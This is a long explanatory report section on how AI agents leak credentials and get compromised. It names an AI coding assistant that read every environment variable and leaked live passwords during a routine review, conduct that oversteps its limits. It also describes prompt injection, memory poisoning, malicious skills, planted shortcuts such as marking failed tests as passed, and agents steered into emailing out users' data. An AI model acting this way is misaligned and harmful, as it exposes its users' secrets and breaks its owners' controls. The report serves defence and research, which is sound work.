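Counts of leaked secrets give some idea of the scale. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, citing the security company GitGuardian, reports that public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, exposed about 28.65 million secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year. Commits written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to contain one. This doesn't prove that the assistants caused the leaks, because the people and projects that use them may differ from the rest. The totals also depend on the counting method. For 2024, SC Media gives about 21 million, while Kenney and colleagues quote 23.8 million from GitGuardian's report a year earlier. Some of the leaked secrets may also no longer work.

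Radware's *The New .env* examined the files in which developers write standing instructions for coding agents. It found hundreds of public GitHub projects with a live password or access key in one of these files, including keys to paid AI services and to cloud databases containing real data. An agent routinely reads its instruction file, so a key stored there starts at the propagation stage.

### Leaks without an attacker

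An ordinary mistake can expose stored credentials. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leaked material included production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. Udinmwen faults agents for lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. The account rests partly on the assistant's own admission, which is weak evidence unless logs support it, because a model can convincingly describe something it did not do.

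An assistant that needs one setting could plausibly open the whole file, bringing every secret in it into the assistant's context. The harness may then copy those secrets into logs and transcripts, even if the assistant never uses them.

A saved permission can also contain a secret. When a user approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chooses "Don't ask again", the program stores the command in a settings file. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and the developer may later publish it with the rest of the project. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

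InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) counts 2,282 leaked secrets, with 1,122 in the local settings file and 1,160 in shared settings, saved chat transcripts and the projects' version histories. The Hacker News instead gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file. On either account, more than 2,000 credentials leaked, about half of them outside the file where the problem started. Version histories are a particular problem because they keep old copies of a file after its owner has deleted the secret from the current one.

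### Why each integration adds several leak routes

An agent with six tools that read data and four that can send data out has 6 × 4 = 24 possible leak routes. Whatever a reading tool returns goes into the context window, and the model can pass anything in that window to any sending tool. Adding another sending tool therefore creates six more routes, and adding another reading tool to the original set creates four.

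With r reading tools and s sending tools, the number of routes is r × s. Many integrations do both jobs, since an email connection can usually read and send. Adding one of those to the same agent adds

(r + 1)(s + 1) − rs = r + s + 1

routes, which comes to 11 here and takes the total from 24 to 35. A company that approves integrations one at a time may judge each of them reasonable without anyone considering the combinations.

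An agent with six reading tools and four sending tools has 24 possible routes for data to leave, but some matter more than others. A route from the payroll file to an email is more serious than one from a public weather report, which is harmless. A harness can also block particular pairs of tools. The count is most useful for showing the effect of dividing the tools between agents. Two separate agents, each with three reading tools and two sending tools, have 6 + 6 = 12 routes in total. If both can read and write the same memory, however, data can cross between them and all 24 routes return.

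An attacker can steal data by steering an agent only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls these three conditions the "lethal trifecta". For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails cannot pass the company's secrets to a stranger if it has no way to send anything out.

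It is easy to overlook some of the tools that can send data out of an organization. A web search sends its query to another company's server, and outsiders can read anything an agent uploads to a public code repository. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that coding agents posted internal images from more than 300 organizations, including billing records. The agents needed only permission to upload files as part of their ordinary work.

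Long-term memory makes the combination harder to spot because the three parts don't have to appear in the same session. On day 20 the office assistant may be working only with the manager's own files, but its memory already contains the untrusted content from day 0. A safeguard that checks each session separately would notice the problem only if it treated memories of unknown origin as untrusted.

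Removing one of the three parts prevents data theft but leaves other kinds of harm possible. An agent can delete a database or pay a false invoice without sending private information to anyone.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In most of the large, well-documented losses through AI integrations so far, attackers stole tokens from the supplier. A supplier that connects its product to thousands of customers' accounts holds a token for each connection, so one break-in can give an attacker access to many companies' accounts.

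Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. It connects through OAuth to the Salesforce account where a company keeps its customer records, and copies prospective customers' chat messages into that account (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The attackers entered through Salesloft's GitHub account. They had access to it between March and June 2025, according to findings by the investigator Mandiant on Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

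*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat-intelligence group, describes how the attackers used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They exported large volumes of data, including records of users, sales and support cases, then searched it for more secrets, such as AWS keys, passwords and credentials for the data platform Snowflake. People paste passwords into support tickets, so a token that could read only customer records could lead an attacker to credentials for a company's cloud servers.

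The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens' scope limited the attackers to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so they could not reach the rest of each company's mail.

In August, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected by the theft. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later article by The Hacker News (2025). Some of the organizations Google counted may have lost nothing, and the 22 exclude any affected companies that had not yet investigated or chose to stay silent.

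Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from 22 March. Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a problem that day, so the intrusion went undetected for 151 days. The known theft of Salesforce data happened only in the last two weeks of that period. Even an alarm that caught the unusual exports immediately would have gone off more than four months after the first break-in.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which stopped the theft there. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that tokens had been stolen, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Google reported the token theft on 26 August. Two days later, Google confirmed the email thefts, revoked the email tokens, and advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

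The cleanup also depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by changing the keys that identified Drift to other services, but customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to cancel that key themselves at the other service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

The token stolen in the Vercel breach came from Context.ai's "AI Office Suite", which launched in June 2025. Its agents made documents and presentations and could also act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let an employee approve such broad access alone.

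The attacker broke into Context.ai's AWS environment and took the tokens of some of the suite's users. According to Vercel's bulletin, the attacker used the employee's token to reach the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then customers' environment variables. Vercel has not published the exact method for each step.

Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which hid its value even from people with internal access, and the attacker appears not to have read the variables marked this way. But the setting was off by default. An unmarked variable might hold a database password or a key to a payment service, so the theft could expose systems well beyond Vercel. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 of them in one place.

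Vercel does not give the total number affected. Its bulletin first refers to a "limited subset" of customers and later to a small number of additional accounts. Vercel also says the wider compromise of Context.ai's application may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations.

Accounts differ on when the compromise began. In its first analysis, dated 20 April, Trend Micro put the start at around June 2024 and the dwell time at about 22 months. A day later it corrected these to February 2026 and about two months, based on reports that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention an infection and dates the intrusion into its AWS environment to March. Vercel gives no start date.

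The 22-month figure is almost certainly wrong. Trend Micro withdrew it, and it would place the compromise a year before Context.ai released the product whose tokens the attacker stole. The February date is plausible but less certain than the March one. A compromise in March would have occurred 19 to 49 days before Vercel disclosed it on 19 April.

A Vercel customer said that OpenAI had sent a notice on 10 April about a leaked key that existed only on Vercel. The notice may have been an early warning to customers, but Trend Micro treats this as a single public report, which doesn't establish that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

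Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March, hired investigators and closed the AWS environment. It did not realize that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens until Vercel supplied information in April. Closing the environment did not disable any tokens the attacker had already copied. In its bulletin, Vercel doesn't identify the step that shut the attacker out. It tells customers to rotate any exposed secrets and warns that deleting a project is not enough, because a stolen password still gives access to its database. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

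### What stolen tokens can teach about steered agents

Both incidents were thefts from suppliers of AI tools. Nobody has reported that hidden text steered an agent in either case, so they provide no evidence about how often prompt injection or memory poisoning works.

An attacker who steered an agent with Drift's access to Salesforce could, in principle, have it run the same queries that the stolen tokens made possible, because the agent would have the same scope. GitGuardian makes this point about an incident called GitLost, in which a prompt injection led an agent to misuse its existing access to code repositories. The attacker did not need to steal a credential, and the agent's excessive access determined how much the attacker could reach.

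An attacker who steers the agent could probably do less than these incidents suggest, because someone who steals credentials works outside the harness, where no user has to confirm a request and the model cannot refuse it. A steered agent is still subject to its harness's limits, though there may be very few if it has broad permissions and needs no confirmations.

However, steering an agent can be harder to notice than stealing its tokens. Salesloft published the network addresses that Drift normally uses and told its partners to treat any use of a Drift token from elsewhere as suspicious. That is a good test for theft, but a steered agent would pass it because its requests come from the usual address, with the usual token, from an application that the user approved.

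Revoking a token cuts off a thief who has no other way in, but it stops a steered agent only until the user reconnects the service. If the poisoned entry is still in memory, the agent will then have a new token and the same false information.

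## How do installed and self-written skills carry a compromise further?

Like a poisoned memory, a malicious skill can steer an agent, but it can also include code that uses the agent's access directly. The agent's user can install a skill that a stranger has published, or the agent can write one from its own past work.

### What a skill contains and when it runs

Anthropic introduced the most common format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. A skill in this format is a folder. Its one required file contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language, and the author can add scripts, templates and further instructions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe how an agent loads a skill in three steps:

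1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context window.
2. When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions and opens the full instructions of any skill that looks relevant.
3. Those instructions may send the agent to other files in the folder or tell it to run a script. The script's output enters the context window, but its code does not.

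This design saves space in the context window, but it helps attackers. A malicious description can influence the model as soon as the user installs the skill, even if the agent never uses it. The model also sees only the output a script returns. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this with a skill that appeared to make GIF images. Its script returned normal output while it downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files.

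A skill usually runs with the agent's permissions, which depend on the harness. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, but in Claude Code it has the user's full access to the machine unless the user turns on isolation. A skill can list the tools it needs, but the standard doesn't require a harness to enforce the list. Claude Code applies the list when authorizing tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

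The user normally approves a skill once, at installation. Li and colleagues write A for everything the agent can do and D for what the skill declares. The user expects to approve only D, but the approval covers A. In any later session, the skill can therefore use the undeclared capabilities, A \ D, without asking again, which makes them part of the blast radius. The approval is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so whoever controls the skill can change its instructions later and keep the approval.

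### Skills that an agent writes for itself

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers, describes skills as procedural memory, or knowledge of how to do something. An agent identifies a recurring task, refines its approach over several attempts and condenses the steps into a reusable routine. Whenever Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, succeeds at a new task, it treats its solution as a candidate skill.

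A self-written skill has no publisher to check and doesn't pass through a registry's scanners. Its real source is whatever the agent read in the sessions it learned from. Suppose the office assistant pays an invoice on day 20 under the influence of the poisoned entry, then saves the steps as its routine for paying suppliers. The attacker's text has shaped a skill that lists the assistant as its author, and deleting the day-0 entry won't remove the skill.

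Self-written skills can be poor even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average and self-generated ones lowered them by 1.3. An owner who turns off automatic skill-writing may therefore lose little.

A bad skill can do more damage than a bad fact because it already contains the actions for the agent to take. A false bank account number affects payments to one supplier, whereas a payment skill that skips confirmation affects payments to every supplier. Skills can call other skills, so one bad skill may become part of several larger ones. Colleagues can also copy a skill's folder to their own agents.

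A skill that can write files can also change the standing instructions the agent loads in every session, so its effects can outlast the skill itself. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill whose setup script made the harness fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of each session, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

Procedures are not necessarily easier to exploit than facts. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarizes an experiment on a live OpenClaw agent in which poisoning the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge raised the attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Skills fall under capabilities and stored facts under knowledge, so the two kinds of poisoning had similar success rates, but they differ in how much a single successful attack can do.

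### ClawHavoc, early 2026

OpenClaw's users get most of their skills from ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026, publishing a skill there took only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The project did not require code review for submissions, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026).

The attackers behind the ClawHavoc campaign gave their skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated the download counts. One skill reached the top of its category. The skills looked useful but told the user or agent to install a "prerequisite". SC Media reported that this was a keystroke recorder on Windows and a script that fetched more malware on macOS. The malware stole keys for AI services and server logins, passwords saved in browsers, and cryptocurrency wallets. Victims had to replace those credentials as well as delete the skill.

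Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, found the campaign with the help of his OpenClaw assistant, Alex. According to CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions*, the assistant raised the registry's lack of vetting, which led to an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Yomtov and Alex found 341 malicious skills and linked 335 of them to one campaign. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) is a first-person account by the assistant, so it is hard to judge how much of the work Yomtov did himself.

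Two larger counts followed, one from Koi and one from the Chinese security company Antiy.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Malicious skills | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | An audit of all 2,857 listed skills |
| 5 February | Antiy | At least 1,184 | Skills attributed to twelve publisher accounts |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Continued scanning as the registry passed 10,700 skills |

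Antiy's count of 1,184 is eleven days older than Koi's 824, so the dates don't fit *ASTELD*'s account of one total that rose from 341 to 1,184 as the investigation widened. Koi's count rose as the registry grew, but the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Antiy attributed skills to publishers, one of whom accounted for 677. A count by publisher can exceed an audit of current listings if it includes skills that the registry has already removed, though this may not explain the whole gap.

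Other companies used different samples and definitions and got very different results. Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed early on, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Snyk confirmed them in 76 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, or 1.9%.

These figures count skills, not victims or attackers. The totals are large mostly because skills were easy to publish. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 569 of them.

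Removing a malicious skill from a registry is not enough to contain it. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another registry, skills.sh, accumulated more than 1.7 million installations, though that figure may overstate the number of victims because the attackers also manipulated the skill's ranking. The hosting platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines. The skill format has no way to recall installed copies.

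### MemoryGraft and poisoned experience

An attacker may be able to plant a bad procedure without publishing a skill. Some agents keep records of successful tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples when a new task arrives.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested an attack on such records with a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best. They gave the agent a documentation file containing code, which the agent ran. The code built a store of 110 supposed past successes. Of these, 100 were ordinary and 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, marking failed tests as passed and uploading files to an outside server. Labels described the shortcuts as validated and safe.

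The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store. The agent combined results from searches by shared words and by similar meaning, so a poisoned record needed to match a request in only one of these ways.

Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. They don't report how often the agent skipped a check or uploaded a file. They also wrote the requests and the competing harmless records themselves, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would retrieve the poisoned records when its memory also holds records from a year of real work.

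The attack also assumes that the agent will run code from a document it has just read. An attacker who can arrange that can already do serious damage in the first session. The poisoned store extends the attack beyond that session, and if the store is shared, later users can retrieve the bad examples too.

Evidence on whether agents imitate such examples is mixed. In the GhostWriter tests, the design that stored memories as examples of earlier tasks was the least likely to act on a poisoned entry. But Zheng and colleagues summarize a study in which attacks that built a backdoor in OpenClaw's workspace over several steps succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted single-turn injections.

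### What scanners catch

ClawHub now scans skills before publishing them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills from a 31 May 2026 snapshot. VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about seventy antivirus engines. A static analyzer searches code and text for dangerous patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model, looks for instructions that claim too much authority or don't disclose what they do.

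At least one of the three scanners raised a flag on 35,600 of the skills (52.8%), and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. The 468 skills flagged by all three make up 0.69% of the total and 1.3% of the flagged skills.

The 0.69% partly reflects how differently the scanners behave. SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of skills, VirusTotal 7.75% and the static analyzer 6.57%, so all three could not have agreed on more than 6.57%. If their flags were independent, the expected overlap would be

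0.4871 × 0.0775 × 0.0657 ≈ 0.25%

or about 167 skills. The actual overlap is nearly three times that, so the scanners do agree more often than chance would predict.

A skill that handles health data can deserve a SkillSpector warning about sensitive access while containing no malware for VirusTotal to find, so the scanners' disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is faulty or that half of ClawHub is malicious. It also doesn't show which scanner is right, because the registry's final verdicts came almost entirely from GPT-5.5 rather than people. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which have an interest in defending the scanners, but the researchers have published the data for others to check.

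The results show that neither a single scanner nor unanimous agreement is a good basis for blocking skills. Of the 206 skills that the registry's automated review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged only 14, so requiring all three scanners to agree would have caught 14 at most. Another 50 were not flagged by any scanner.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills, chosen to represent a pool of 276 whose files had not changed since March. The scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention, VirusTotal caught 25%, and static analysis caught 22%. The reviewers judged that about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged also needed attention. They flagged any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, so these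 percentages are not malware detection rates.

*MalSkillBench* measures malware detection. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills, including the 703 from ClawHub and 3,214 that they generated and ran in a sandbox to confirm the malicious behavior. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. The table shows five of the twelve scanner configurations they tested.

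| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

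Sentry's scanner looks excellent at 98.4%, but about half of the benchmark is malicious. In a registry where a share m of the skills is malicious, a scanner that catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest has a precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) of

mc / (mc + (1 − m)f)

If 1% of skills are malicious, Sentry's precision would be about 4%. Among 10,000 skills, it would catch about 98 of the 100 malicious ones and also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. That could still help decide which skills people should review, but few registries could block every skill it flags. The true false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower, because Guo and colleagues used downloads and ClawHub's own screening to choose the harmless set, and attackers have beaten both.

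VirusTotal's detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, because most of them delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly. It would work well against a repeat of ClawHavoc, but poorly if the attacker changed method.

### Signing, fixed versions and review

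A digital signature can confirm who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. Koc and colleagues list signing as a proposed step that ClawHub had not yet implemented. If the registry also verified publishers' identities, signing would make it much harder to imitate a popular skill's publisher. But a malicious publisher can also sign a skill, so a signature doesn't show that the skill is safe.

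Srivastava and He suggest that an agent use a protected key to sign the record of each task that succeeds and passes validation, and that the harness ignore any record without a valid signature. They have not tested this. Signing should stop records that an attacker's code writes directly into the store, provided the code can't use the key. It would not stop the office assistant from signing a routine it learned while following an attacker's instructions, because the assistant did carry out those steps.

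Pinning a skill to a fixed version guards against changes made after the user approves it. The harness records a fingerprint of the skill's files at approval and asks the user again if the files change. Li and colleagues note that approving every update would be a nuisance, and suggest asking only about larger changes. Skill authors can also pin the versions of any outside software their scripts use, which takes little effort and prevents an attacker from substituting a malicious release.

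However, a fingerprint covers only the files in the folder. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security distributed a skill that told agents to consult a web page they controlled. They added the attack to that page after the skill had passed review, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files never changed, and every scanner the researchers tried cleared it. They also found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside instructions.

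The natural time to review a self-written skill is before the agent saves it. A reviewer would need to see the steps, the credentials they use and any outside content the agent read while learning them. Without that outside content, a planted shortcut could look like an ordinary time-saver, especially if it is labeled as validated. Curated skills performed better in SkillsBench, which is some reason to involve people, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a reviewer would notice an attack.

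Review also takes time, and skills in public registries get far too little of it. ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, and Xiong and Zhang found that 78% had no stars or comments. One office's assistant should produce few enough new skills for someone to read them.

### Separate permissions for each skill

If each skill had its own permissions, a skill for filing expenses could read receipts and edit one spreadsheet but not make payments. Phones already limit apps this way. Unit 42 warns that a malicious OpenClaw skill currently gains complete control over the agent's identity once installed, because nothing separates the skill from the agent's authority. Li and colleagues argue that the skill standard itself would have to change, since a harness can't rely on declarations that skill authors may leave incomplete. Some skills also need broad access, such as one that edits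 documents anywhere in a project.

Limits are easier to apply to scripts than to instructions. A script can run as a separate process with its own restrictions, but the instructions of several skills can share one context window, so the harness may be unable to trace a tool call to a particular skill. The standard has an optional setting that runs a skill in its own context window, which would help, but harnesses don't have to support it.

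The harness can instead check every action against the owner's rules, whichever skill prompted it. Taneja and Weber (2026) tested such a gate, made by their employer, in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They found 705 skills that ClawHub's scanners and final review had all cleared, but whose instructions were to download a script and run it immediately, which many organizations forbid. One publisher was responsible for 506 of them. In a live test with 53 cleared skills whose instructions included a high-risk action, the agent attempted such an action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped it every time.

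The gate did less well when Taneja and Weber disguised forbidden commands. It detected an average of 52% of them across eight disguises, and it missed every case that split the download and the execution into separate steps. It also runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there could turn it off.

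## How much damage does dividing memory prevent, and at what cost?

The office assistant keeps everything it remembers in one place, so it can retrieve a note from a stranger's email while preparing a payment. Dividing the memory limits which entries a session can save, retrieve or act on. In tests on an email assistant, one simple division cut an attack's success rate from 85% to 5%. A stricter rule cut it to zero but also prevented the assistant from replying to an email it had just read.

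### Four ways to divide a memory

An owner can divide memory by user, by agent, by task, or by how trustworthy the source is.

| Division | Spread it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| By user | One person's poisoned entry reaching a colleague's sessions | Poison that arrives in the user's own email |
| By agent | An entry moving from the agent that reads email to the one that requests payments | Anything the agents send each other in messages or files |
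| By task | An entry saved while sorting the inbox influencing work on code | The next task of the same kind |
| By source | A stranger's text passing as the user's own wishes | Text whose source the harness gets wrong |

Dividing memory by user would not help the office manager, who is the assistant's only user. Dividing it by task would keep the day-0 entry away from payments, but it would also keep out useful facts that arrived by email, such as a supplier's new phone number. Dividing it by agent can also limit which credentials each agent holds, because the agent that reads strangers' email doesn't need the payment token.

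Ding and colleagues would set a boundary for each stored item by recording which users, tasks, tools and groups may use it. Summarizing or copying an item should never widen that list.

The harness has to enforce these boundaries, because the model may not follow an instruction to keep one customer's notes out of another's work. Microsoft advises controlling access to memory with deterministic software outside the model. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) asked an assistant to save only what its user had said. They found this very unreliable even after repeated instructions, and left that set-up out of their results.

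Dividing memory can be simple to enforce. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which an assistant disclosed one user's information to another because it searched everyone's entries together. Keeping separate stores, filtering entries by owner, and checking who owned the search results each prevented this kind of disclosure.

### How shared memory carries contamination

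If several people share an agent, one person's session can save an entry that the agent later retrieves while handling another person's request. The agent then acts for the second person, with whatever access that person has given it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues demonstrated this on real multi-user agents in *MURMUR* (2025). Ordinary-looking messages from one user poisoned the shared state, and the agents later took the actions that user wanted while working for other users.

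Shared memory can also cause damage by accident. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which one user's harmless entries spoil another user's results. For instance, if someone in sales teaches a shared assistant that "the report" means the weekly one, the finance department may start getting the wrong report.

Agents that share memory have the same problem. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) points out that a poisoned entry may look like a harmless preference until the system promotes it to shared memory or another agent reuses it. Before showing a shared entry to another agent, its proposed defense checks whether that agent may use the entry and whether the entry is still active. Controlling who can read an entry solves only part of the problem. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists unauthorized leaks as one of four failures, alongside outdated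 facts that keep circulating, unresolved contradictions, and lost records of where an entry came from.

Strict separation stops employees from reusing a routine that a colleague has already taught the assistant, so they may have to repeat the same work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise that shares reusable experience between users and keeps their preferences separate. This protects personal details, but a poisoned procedure could still spread to everyone.

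Even if every user has a private memory, contamination can spread through the documents they exchange. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulated 36 workflows in which 3 to 12 people each had their own OpenClaw assistant. The assistants could not contact each other or read each other's memories, and they read and wrote documents only when their users asked.

From one poisoned document, the attacker's goal spread to the memories of 38% of assistants on average with GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results reflect a determined attacker, since the researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. All the assistants in a simulation ran the same model.

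Resetting one assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next contaminated document can poison it again. In a larger simulation with 30 assistants, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections, some directly and some through other assistants. If effort is limited, it would therefore make sense to screen the most widely read documents first. The main version of the attack depended on an outside server, so a harness that lets assistants contact only approved addresses would block that version.

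### Trojan Hippo: one email and 100 harmless sessions

*Trojan Hippo*, published in May 2026, tests how well different restrictions protect one user's memory. The assistant can read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward email. The attacker sends it a single message, which places an instruction in its memory. When the user later discusses money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents, the assistant emails the attacker what the user said.

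The researchers tried four memory designs: a list of facts that the harness loads every time, facts extracted by Mem0, a searchable store that returns the eight closest passages from past conversations, and a running history that loses its oldest text when the context window is full.

The attacks were adaptive. A program wrote variations of the email, tried them on a practice copy of the assistant, and improved the ones that came closest to working. It repeated this for each subject, memory design and defense. Das and colleagues then tested the best email for each subject on four new conversations. With five subjects, each reported rate comes from 20 tests, so a single test changes the rate by 5 percentage points.

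After 100 harmless sessions and with no defense, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design, and in 15–85% on GPT-5-mini. In the full series of tests on Gemini, the success rate did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions rose from 0 to 100. Those sessions didn't cover the sensitive subjects, which may explain why they didn't crowd out the planted entry.

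The individual rates are rough. When the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless conversations, results for the searchable store had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study is more useful for comparing the defenses than for estimating the risk with a current model.

### What each defense cost

Das and colleagues tested four defenses. One stores only the user's messages, not the assistant's replies or tool outputs. Another stops saving to memory for the rest of the session once the assistant opens the inbox. A third limits each memory entry to 80 characters, which can separate the attacker's instruction from the words that would cause it to be retrieved.

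The fourth is information-flow control, which labels data by origin and uses those labels to block actions, regardless of the model's output. Data that untrusted content may have influenced is labeled tainted. The harness lets the assistant save and retrieve tainted entries but blocks it from sending email in any session where it has handled tainted data.

The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable store. Utility is the success rate on harmless tasks, out of 100.

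| Defense | Average utility | Harmonic mean of utility | Attack success after 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 85% |
| Storing only user messages | 89 | 70 | 5% |
| No writes after untrusted reading | 71 | 0 | 5% |
| Short entries | 89 | 88 | 30% |
| Information-flow control | 71 | 0 | 0% |

A rate of 5% means one successful attack in 20 tests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%. An assistant with no memory also leaked once in 20 tests, so some of the remaining successes may not have come through memory, perhaps because the malicious email was still in the inbox. The 0% for information-flow control is more certain because it follows from the rule itself.

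Short entries were the weakest defense. With the list of facts, they left Gemini's attack success rate at 85%, the same as with no defense.

The utility scores cover seven kinds of task. Under information-flow control, the assistant scored 95 on one, 100 on four and 0 on two. The ordinary average is

(95 + 4 × 100 + 2 × 0) / 7 ≈ 71

The harmonic mean is 7 divided by the sum of the reciprocals (1/x) of the seven scores. As any score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so the harmonic mean also approaches zero. The harmonic mean of 0 here shows that the assistant completely failed at least one kind of task, whereas the average of 71 alone could also describe an assistant that is somewhat worse at everything.

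Information-flow control and the ban on writes have the same average but break different tasks. Under information-flow control, the assistant could not reply to an email the user had just opened, even if the user dictated the reply. Under the ban on writes, it could send that reply but could not remember anything the user said after opening the inbox.

The average of 71 for information-flow control may be too high. One of the tasks that scored 100 was replying to an email using facts from earlier, trusted sessions, but the rule would block this according to the paper's description. If that task had also scored 0, the average would be 56.

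The best choice depends on what the user needs. Das and colleagues propose weights for different kinds of user, though these are guesses because no public data exist on how people use such assistants. With these weights applied to the scores above, information-flow control keeps about 90% utility for someone who mostly wants the assistant to remember things and about 72% for someone who mostly wants help with email. Storing only user messages keeps about 87% for the first user and 90% for the second.

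Storing only user messages therefore looks like the best compromise for an email assistant. Its main drawback in these tests was that the assistant forgot its own suggestions; its score for recalling them fell from 95 to 25. But the defense works only if the user's messages are free of malicious instructions, and a user may paste in a stranger's email or click a "Summarize with AI" link that contains a hidden instruction. Scheduled inbox checks, like those in the MemGhost tests, have no user messages, so the assistant would learn nothing from them.

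### The information-flow rule, step by step

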